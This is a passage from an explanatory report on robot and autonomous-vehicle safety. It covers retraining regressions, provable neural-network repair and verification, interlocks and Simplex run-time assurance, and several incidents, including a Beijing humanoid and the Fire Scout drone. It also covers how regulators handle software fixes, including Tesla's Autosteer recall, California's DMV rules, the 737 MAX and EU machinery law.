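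The figures from Xu and colleagues come from far more runs. After retraining for moved cameras, X-VLA's overall success rate rose by 7 points, but it fell in five of the six other conditions. The largest drop was 10.7 points, so at least 10.7 per cent of episodes in that condition went from success to failure. The share is higher if any other episodes went from failure to success.

*ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips in image classifiers include mistakes made with high confidence, so engineers may miss some if they check only the cases where the old policy was unsure. The safer approach is to compare the two versions case by case in regression testing, and to treat any newly failed safety case as a reason to reject the update, whatever the average result. Some policies behave slightly differently on each run, so engineers should also run the old version twice to see how many cases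 flip by chance.

Retraining can change the kinds of failure too. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), two rounds of retraining raised average success from 79 to 93 per cent on one set of tasks. But the programs the researchers had developed to detect and recover from an earlier version's failures no longer covered the new version's failures and had to be revised. A company that relies on a monitor to override its policy should therefore test the monitor again after each retraining.

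In one of the study's examples, the retrained policy got into the same kind of failure as before and then recovered by itself. Recovering this way is good enough for picking up a cup, but a robot that drives into the road and then turns back has still had a containment failure.

### Repairs with a proof

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method offers a guarantee that retraining can't. Engineers list inputs and the acceptable outputs for each. The method then finds the smallest change to one layer of the network that produces an acceptable output for every input on the list, or shows that no change to that layer can do so.

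In the small network above, a single weight determined both the size of a term and the point at which it switched on. The method separates these roles by making two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines when each term is on, while the engineers change the other, which supplies the values. The outputs then change in direct proportion to the changes in a layer's weights, so ordinary linear programming software can quickly find the smallest change.

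In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, the output at x = 0.5 has to move from −0.5 to somewhere between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5 from −1 to somewhere between −0.2 and 0. Let a and b be the amounts added to the weights on x in the first and second terms. Then the requirements are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8 and

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b ≤ 0.

The smallest total change is a = 0.6 and b = 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, as required. However, the requirements do not cover x = 1, which lies between the two guaranteed points. The original network's output passed smoothly through −1 there. The repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it, so a robot steered by this output would jerk as the reading crossed 1.

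The same limit applies to a real incident. Engineers could list every camera image from the seconds before a robot went through a door, and the method could guarantee the right response to each. The next time the robot approached the door, its camera would record slightly different images. The robot's responses to those would probably improve too, but they would not be guaranteed.

For networks whose output is made up of straight-line pieces, Sotoudeh and Thakur can extend the guarantee to infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear photograph and the same photograph in fog. In practice, this works for ranges with one or two dimensions. One dimension can describe the density of fog in a given picture, but not everything that might differ between two approaches to a door.

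The largest network they describe is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. The smallest robot policy that Xu and colleagues tested is about 1,200 times bigger. Later methods have relaxed some of the restrictions. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites one that guarantees that a repair stays small and local, and another that preserves the network's original structure instead of splitting it in two. *WARP* (2026) aims to repair the inner layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a guarantee for every example on the repair list. It reports that earlier provable repairs of transformers changed only the final layer, and that methods for inner layers had worked only on small networks. The networks in *WARP* classify text rather than control robots.

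Another approach replaces the human in the retraining loop with a program that searches a specified range for an input the network gets wrong. The engineers retrain the network on that input, and the program searches again. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, the network is correct throughout the range. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this loop ends for some restricted problems, but shows that it may never end in a more general setting.

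### Neural network verification in 2026

An exhaustive search of this kind is called neural network verification. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, which attracted eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. In their report on the 2026 contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. The test problems give a good idea of what the tools attempt:

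| Problem | Network | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 300 neurons | Ranges of five numbers that describe the aircraft |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |
| Recognising small images with a transformer | Two or three layers | Changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness scale |
| Recognising objects from an indoor robot's camera | Four or six layers | Camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns of 0.00025 degrees |
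| Keeping a simple machine within safe limits | Networks for systems described by two to six numbers | Every state within set bounds |

The indoor camera problem is far from the conditions of a working robot, whose camera moves more than a hundredth of a millimetre whenever a wheel turns. The transformers are also much weaker than those in use. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to give tools a chance of proving something about them, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. A tool can prove that such a network's answer will not change when the picture gets slightly brighter, but that is no help if the answer is already wrong.

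The last problem in the table is the closest to containment. The task is to prove that a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in one, much like the braking proof for a robot near a line. This is feasible because a few numbers describe the whole system. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations show an open door. Without that definition, even a much faster tool couldn't check that the robot stops for every image of an open door.

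The tools can also make mistakes. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one, and they include some test problems only to catch faulty tools. Because of rounding, a computer running the network may also get a slightly different result from the exact mathematics. For an input very close to the limit, that difference can decide whether the network passes.

Verification is useful for small networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as one that chooses a speed from a distance and a braking rate. For a policy with billions of weights that steers by camera, engineers can measure how often a failure recurs after retraining, but they can't yet prove that the failure won't recur.

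## What can be enforced from outside the robot's control software?

If engineers can't prove that a learned policy will stop at an open door, they can add a separate safety function that stops the robot. This function doesn't correct the fault, but it limits the consequences, whether the fault is in the planner, the training data or a recent patch. AECL left much of this protection out of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, so its software faults harmed patients.

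Such protection can be simple. Promobot could have kept IR77 in the yard by fitting the site gate with a switch that stopped the robot whenever the gate opened. Because IR77 moved around, the switch would have had to signal it by radio, and the robot would also have needed to stop whenever it lost the signal.

### What the common safety functions do

| Safety function | What it detects | What it does | What it depends on |
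|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Whether the gate is shut | Stops the robot when the gate opens | A fence without gaps, and staff who don't bypass the switch |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | Stops all hazardous movement | Somebody noticing in time and reaching the button |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot's speed and its distance from people | Slows or stops the robot before it can reach anyone | Sensors that detect everybody, and a known stopping distance |
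| Force limiting | Contact, usually through the load on the joints | Keeps the force of a collision below the level that injures | The shape of the tool and the part of the body it hits |
| Geofence | The robot's position | Stops the robot at a line on a map, or turns it back | An accurate position and an accurate map |

Force limits need particular care because the same push can be harmless or harmful. For example, a robot that is safe with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that designers need pressure limits for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces. It also distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and pushing an arm aside.

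A geofence is often the least independent of the five, because it may use the same position estimate as the route planner, including any error. Engineers could make it independent by giving it its own satellite receiver or by burying a wire along the boundary for the robot to detect. Waymo's weather and map restrictions also had the weakness of relying on someone to predict where the danger would be.

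### How engineers rate a safety function

ISO 13849 is the international standard for rating the parts of a machine's controls that perform safety functions. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, divides these parts into a sensor, logic and an actuator. For a gate, they might be a switch on the door, a small safety controller and a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts power to the motors.

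A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act. For example, the contactor's contacts might weld together and keep the motors running. A broken wire that stops the robot needlessly is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure.

Designers first ask how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The answers determine the required performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e. Level d corresponds to at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or between one every ten million hours and one every million hours, according to a summary by Certifico.

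ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies these ratings to particular functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition required only a few. Part 2, which covers complete installations, suggests level d for a protective stop, such as the one triggered by a gate, and for a function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second or less. It suggests only level c for an emergency stop. Designers may choose another level if they justify it with a fuller risk assessment.

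*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes two ways to meet the usual requirement for safety functions in the robot itself, both rated at level d. The maker can use a structure in which no single fault disables the function, or a simpler structure if the rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Very weak robots need only level b. To qualify, a robot must have no more than 10 kilograms of moving parts, a top speed of no more than 250 millimetres a second and a maximum force of no more than 50 newtons, without relying on any safety function to stay within these limits.

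Engineers calculate the system's rate of dangerous failure by adding the rates of its parts. In an invented example, the gate switch fails dangerously 1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the contactor 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The total, 3 × 10⁻⁷, is under the limit. A cheaper switch with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would raise the total to 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is still within level d but too high for the simpler structure.

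### Why a small component can support a bigger claim

A rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous running, which is longer than anyone tests a gate. Manufacturers may already know the failure rates of their switches and relays, and engineers can work out what happens when each one breaks. They can't do this for a route planner with a million lines of code or a policy with a billion weights.

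The calculation also gives an upper limit on how often the robot can get out through the gate, regardless of its planner. Even if the planner sends the robot to the gate at every opportunity, the robot can get out only after the interlock has failed dangerously. If staff repair the interlock after every exit, exits can't be more frequent than dangerous failures, so they average at most one in 2.3 million hours.

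Under the zero-failure bound, the company would need nearly 7 million hours without an exit to support the same claim from the planner's record, and it might have to start again after each software release. The interlock doesn't change when the planner does, so the evidence for it remains valid.

The calculated rate covers only random hardware failures. DGUV classifies software faults and design mistakes as systematic faults, which designers have to prevent through careful development because no component's failure rate includes them. If engineers replaced the gate switch with a camera and a neural network, the calculated rate would not include the times the network mistook an open gate for a shut one.

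DGUV also points out that a safety function reduces risk only if its designers defined it correctly. Even a highly rated interlock doesn't protect against a hole in the fence. The interlock must also be truly separate from the control software. A patch to the planner shouldn't be able to affect the interlock, but engineers need to check that it can't. Ferraro and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires makers to explain which tests are necessary after any hardware or software change that can affect a safety function.

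### Simplex and run-time assurance

Cutting the power is a crude response, and for some machines it is the wrong one. A helicopter can't simply stop. The Simplex design therefore switches control to a second, simpler program. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers and installing updates on dangerous machinery while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It works as follows:

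- An untrusted controller does the robot's ordinary work. It can be a neural network or a planner that engineers patched yesterday.
- A trusted controller does something simple, such as braking in a straight line, which engineers can check thoroughly.
- A monitor watches the robot's state and decides which of the two is in control.
- A switching rule tells the monitor when to take control away from the untrusted controller. Engineers have to design this rule for each machine.

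Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, which also includes systems that slightly adjust an unsafe command instead of replacing it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case in which the untrusted controller was human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

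The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the earlier design.

As with the braking rule, engineers can change the untrusted controller without verifying the rest of the system again, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that they still need some confidence in the controller.

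### When the monitor must act

A rule that switched control only when the robot reached the boundary would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, though no controller can prevent the crash.

In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a monitor repeatedly checks whether the robot would remain safe if the untrusted controller stayed in charge until the next check and the trusted controller then took over for good. If not, the monitor switches to the trusted controller immediately. This is the same kind of reasoning as the braking proof, and it guarantees that the trusted controller never takes over too late, provided that the robot starts in a state from which that controller can keep it safe.

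Suppose a robot is approaching a line at 1.5 metres a second, the top speed enforced by a separate device. The monitor checks ten times a second. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, then slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres a second every second.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel until the next check | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Travel before the brakes respond | 1.5 × 0.2 | 0.30 |
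| Braking | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) | 0.75 |
| Largest possible position error | | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.30 |

If a check puts the robot 1.40 metres from the line, the monitor can wait. By the next check the robot will be at 1.25 metres, and the monitor has to switch. The robot then travels another 1.05 metres and stops 20 centimetres short of the line, or 10 if the position was off by the maximum error. If the monitor waited for one more check, the robot could end up 5 centimetres over the line.

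A monitor that acts too early also limits where the robot can work. Suppose the robot is in a room of 6 by 4 metres with a boundary on every side. If the monitor brakes whenever the robot comes within 1.30 metres of a boundary, whatever its speed, the robot can use only about 20 per cent of the floor. If engineers increase the distance to 2 metres for extra safety, the robot can use none of it.

A better rule takes speed into account. At 0.5 metres a second, the same calculation gives 0.33 metres, so a robot that slows down near the edges can use about 74 per cent of the floor. The monitor then also needs a reliable measurement of speed, which adds a possible point of failure. But a monitor that keeps interrupting useful work gives staff a reason to switch it off, and DGUV tells designers to expect people to bypass safeguards.

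### What Simplex depends on

The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the trusted controller both run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects a machine only from faults in the untrusted controller. If the monitor and both controllers run on the same computer and it freezes, none of them can apply the brakes.

Shared sensors can also undermine the separation between the monitor and the planner. If both use the same camera, and low sun makes a glass door look like open space, both will be wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different types of sensor to make such shared failures less likely. This is fairly easy when the rule is a boundary on a map, but much harder for a rule such as "stop for people", because the monitor then has to recognise people, and the best programs for that are usually learned too.

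*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof still depends on the checks predicting the aircraft's motion correctly.

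### When stopping is dangerous

Every safety function needs a safe state to put the robot in. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, that is usually standing still without power. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and stranded Cruise cars have obstructed emergency crews. The safest state for a car depends on the traffic around it, so choosing it requires much more information than a gate switch provides.

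A legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, and if one loses power "it can fall over and crush you", a safety engineer said in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The makers told the newspaper that they didn't know of any humanoid that had killed or seriously hurt someone.

A safe distance has to allow for the robot falling when its power is cut. Suppose a monitor cuts the power when a robot 1.7 metres tall is one metre from a person. If the robot topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres a second (√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7)), and anyone within 1.7 metres could be underneath. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but if it hit the person, the monitor would still have caused the collision it was meant to prevent.

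The alternative to cutting power is to keep it on and have the robot stand still or kneel. The safety function then depends on more parts than a simple power cutoff does: the battery, the joint motors, the balance sensors and the balance software. The balance software is some of the most complicated on the robot, and it may be the same software that has just gone wrong.

Makers have tried different ways around the problem. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down. Agility's humanoids work inside a clear plastic cage at a car parts factory. The cage is the easiest of the three to assess because it protects people whichever way the robot falls, but it prevents the close contact with people that many companies want humanoids for.

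### Robots that staff could not stop

In August 2026, a video from the World Robot Conference in Beijing showed a humanoid lying on the floor, thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to get it under control. It had reportedly lost the connection to its remote control, an explanation given in both Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) and a brief Adnkronos report.

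Both reports rely on footage from social media. Neither names the robot's maker or quotes an engineer, so the lost link may not be the cause. A balance program that failed to detect the fall could produce similar movements even if the remote was working.

If the reports are right, the robot had no suitable response to a lost signal. Designers can have a remote control send a permission signal several times a second and make the robot enter its safe state when the signal stops. By the time of the video, choosing that state would have been easy, because the robot was already on the floor and cutting the power could not have made it fall.

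Adnkronos also describes a humanoid at the conference that ran too fast, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a protective barrier, which worked without detecting anything.

The evidence is even weaker for an incident at a California restaurant, where a robot waiter reportedly broke plates and hit tables. An employee couldn't stop it with an app, and other people had to hold it still. Mediafax attributes this account to a single outlet, Nexta. Mint mentions a humanoid dancing uncontrollably at a restaurant, which may be the same event.

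An app is a poor emergency stop because the command has to pass through a phone, a network and usually the robot's own software, which may be what has failed. A button that cuts power to the motors doesn't depend on any of these, but someone has to get past the robot's arms to press it.

### The Fire Scout's lost link

The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter built by Northrop Grumman, was programmed to return to base if it lost contact with its operators. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with one about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. Instead of returning, it flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace, about 40 miles from Washington by the Navy's account to CBS News.

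Operators regained control of the helicopter by moving to another ground control station. According to IEEE Spectrum, this happened about half an hour after they lost control, by which time the authorities had nearly sent fighters to intercept the aircraft. Switching stations worked where the automatic procedure had failed, but it depended on the aircraft still being able to receive and obey commands.

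The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's unfortunate action contributed. In Simplex terms, the backup was not trustworthy. An independent device that cut the engine would have been a bad alternative, because the aircraft weighs up to 3,150 pounds and might have fallen on a house.

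The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but flight hours are a poor measure of how well the return procedure worked. The procedure was tested only when an aircraft lost its link, which may have happened only a few times. Engineers can test it more often by deliberately cutting the link over an empty test range.

The Navy grounded the helicopters, imposed operating restrictions and wrote a software modification. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reports that it planned to restart flights on 20 September and move them from Maryland to Yuma, Arizona. The move may have had other reasons, but it also meant the aircraft would be far from Washington if the modification failed.

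### Standards for robots that balance

No published ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal for one that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and some that balance on wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that experts are still reviewing. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). A second part will cover installing the robots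 for particular jobs.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a trade fair or a restaurant. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. ISO 13482 covers robots that serve the public, and ISO lists its revised edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

Beijing Daily (2026) reports that six Chinese national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, with a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. That limit would make it easier for a robot to stop in time, but it would not slow a fall.

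In December 2026, China's industry ministry asked for comments on plans to write nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). One would cover mechanical safety and another electrical safety, according to Xinhua (2026). Each would have to be finished within 18 months, according to 72news.ru (2026). If work starts early in 2027, they could be ready at about the same time as ISO's.

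## Who decides that the robot may return to work?

Even when a patch passes its tests and the safety function works, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the robot to return to work. Who decides depends on the type of robot and the country, and the arrangements differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Arrangement | When the robot may return | Who has to prove what | Example |
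|---|---|---|---|
| The maker certifies its own fix | When the maker is satisfied | The maker has to convince only itself | US vehicle recalls |
| The regulator checks afterwards | Before the check begins | The regulator has to show that the fix is inadequate | US recall queries |
| The regulator approves first | After the approval | The maker has to show that the fix is good enough | California's restrictions on driverless cars; the Boeing 737 MAX |

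Two regulators can respond differently to the same software fix. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Its driving software had shut down moments earlier, apparently because it mistook a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted this as a sufficient remedy for the three cars in the recall. The California DMV withdrew the company's permit and required a safety driver when it restored the permit in late 2022.

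### How a recall works

American car makers certify their own vehicles before selling them. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin after certifying that it met the federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification the same day, but Tesla did not have to wait for the result (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

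Recalls follow the same principle. Under Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, a maker must file a report within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. The report must identify the vehicles, estimate what share of them has the defect, describe the defect and its risks, and list the main events that led to the decision. It must also describe the remedy, although a maker that doesn't have one yet can add it later, as Waymo had to do after its cars drove into floodwater.

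NHTSA does not approve a software remedy before the maker installs it. The law lets the maker choose whether to repair a defective vehicle, replace it or refund its price, and lets NHTSA intervene if the remedy proves inadequate. NHTSA would have little to test a patch against, because the federal standards don't specify how driving software should behave beside a school bus or a row of cones. The advantage of not requiring approval is that a good patch can reach every car within weeks.

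After a recall, the maker reports each quarter how many vehicles have the remedy, but this count doesn't show whether the remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists the remedy as installed in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in Tesla's December 2023 recall, or almost 99 per cent, but NHTSA had begun to doubt the remedy within five months of the recall.

### Tesla's Autosteer recall

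The recall concerned Autopilot, which combines cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. NHTSA had linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes, and Tesla agreed that its controls might not be enough to prevent such misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
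|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, and turns off both steering and cruise control if the driver accidentally overrides the steering |
| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
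| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week ban after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Autopilot's use away from highways is the closest of these to a containment failure. Tesla still allowed drivers to use it there, with stricter supervision.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024. In a query, the agency looks for failures in vehicles that already have the remedy, tests some of them, and sends questions that the maker must legally answer. The agency may then close the query or press for another recall. If the maker refuses, the agency can hold a hearing and order further action.

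By then NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in them. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip on slippery roads. In the other five, the driver accidentally overrode Autosteer while cruise control kept running. The one-pull setting addresses this problem, but it was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update, and a driver could turn it off again while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

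The count doesn't show whether the remedy reduced the crash rate, because NHTSA did not yet know how far the cars had driven. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage, divided by whether Autopilot was on and whether the car had the remedy, and for monthly mileage going back to January 2021. It also asked:

- how many drivers had the one-pull setting on each week;
- whether Tesla had tested the changes on people, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent;
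- why Tesla had later altered the attention checks that were part of the remedy;
- why Tesla had released other updates, including one for skidding on wet roads, outside the recall.

The last question matters beyond Tesla. When a manufacturer issues an update outside a recall, it files no defect report or quarterly figures, so outsiders may never learn that anything needed repair.

The query's current status is unconfirmed, but NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report in the more than two and a half years since it opened the query. Other queries vary widely in length. One into a repair for failing brake and steering assistance lasted over two years (NHTSA, *Loss of Power Brake/Steering Assist Post Recall 22V089 Inspection*, 2026), while another took less than six months (NHTSA, *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures*, 2025). The vehicles normally stay on the road while a query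 is open.

A regulator can also close an investigation without approving the fix. In April 2026, NHTSA ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. Cars had bumped into garage doors, gates and other vehicles, and Tesla had released several updates. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency found the incidents too rare and minor to justify more action, but did not rule out a defect.

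Makers may also claim less for a patch than a regulator needs. NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Tesla's more advanced self-driving software failed to warn drivers promptly in fog and other poor visibility. Tesla said that newer software would have prevented three of them, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), but the company has not made the same claim for the other six.

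### California's targeted restrictions

California licenses driverless cars, so it can make a company justify putting them back on the road. Until 2026 the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the DMV thought a full suspension was too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits two months later, after the dragging accident.

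California's new rules for autonomous vehicles took effect on 28 April 2026. They let the DMV limit a fleet's size, locations, speed and hours of operation, restrict the weather in which it drives, or require a person in the car, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but a restriction can start at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

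To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The California DMV's published rules set no minimum number of miles or encounters and no required confidence level for this decision. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, for Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026, the agency wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

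Leaving the standard open lets the DMV adapt it to the failure, but the company can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency asked for enough. A numerical target would be feasible. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need about 30,000 closures without an entry. If 100 cars with safety drivers each met five closures a day, reaching that number would take about two months. Waymo would have to count every entry a driver prevented as a failure.

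A company needs the DMV's prior approval to add a type of road, a new area or a car model, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to drop a condition such as "not in fog". Ordinary software fixes are not on that list, so a company can release a bad patch without asking the DMV, as long as the cars keep to the same roads and conditions.

Some of the new rules should make such a patch easier to detect. Companies must report their mileage every quarter, and police can issue notices when a car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also demand the software version each car was running during an incident, which would help show whether a failure came from an old fault or a new release. In an emergency, local officials can draw a boundary around an area, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it.

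### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service shows how thorough prior approval can be. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

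Nine days after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This interim measure left the fault in place and relied on pilots to recognise it in time. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) sets out the software changes:

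| Old software | New software |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares two sensors, and a single faulty reading should not activate it |
| It pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it | It acts once, and can act again only after the nose has come down |
| Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was | It stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose |
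| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A rare flight computer failure could move the stabiliser, and pilots had to react quickly | Two flight computers check each other and shut down wrong commands |

The last change addressed a fault that had not caused either crash. Boeing and the FAA found it when they reviewed the whole system, and might have missed it if they had only replayed the accidents. The FAA also decided that safe flight should not depend on how fast a pilot carries out an emergency procedure. A robotaxi that relies on a remote assistant's quick answer would have trouble meeting the same requirement.

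According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), an advisory board of experts who had not worked on the original approval reviewed the changes to the aircraft. The board included staff from NASA and the US Air Force. A separate panel, with members from nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had originally approved the flight controls. Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried out the new training with pilots of varying experience.

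The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to install the software, test the sensors on each aircraft and train their pilots. The agency had spent more than 60,000 hours on the work, but only about 50 of those were its own flight and simulator tests. Most of the evidence came from Boeing, including over 4,000 hours of testing that the agency analysed, even though this was the strictest of the three arrangements.

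The FAA had also approved the original MCAS, so prior approval had already failed once. Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) cites a report that criticised delegating certification work to Boeing and concluded that schedule and cost pressures at Boeing had further compromised safety. Victims' relatives remained critical of the second review, according to Flying.

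Robots rarely get this level of scrutiny, partly because most need no government approval to start work, so regulators have none to withdraw. An airliner also carries well over a hundred people, and its software changes slowly. The FAA's 60,000 hours equal about 30 people working for a year, so a robot maker that released monthly updates would need about 360 reviewers to give each update the same attention.

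### Robots at work and at home

In the European Union, a software change can legally turn a robot into a new machine. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, calls this a substantial modification. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date that a correction to the published text moved from 14 January. A physical or digital change to a machine already in use counts if it meets all of these conditions:

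1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. They have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare that the machine complies with the regulation and put the CE mark on it. Private individuals who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt.

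Suppose a warehouse hires a contractor to double a delivery robot's top speed. The maker never planned for this change, and the robot now needs a second laser scanner connected to its safety controller, so the contractor becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot. If the maker instead releases a patch to keep the robot away from a loading ramp, the maker remains responsible, because it planned the change and the patch is meant to reduce the risk.

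The definition misses some changes that matter. If a contractor retrains the robot's learned policy and the robot becomes more erratic, the change does not meet the definition as long as the existing fence is still adequate. The regulation is stricter where machine learning performs a safety function. If such a system can change its own behaviour, an independent body must take part in the assessment before sale. For five years after each upload, makers must also be able to show which version of the safety software they installed.

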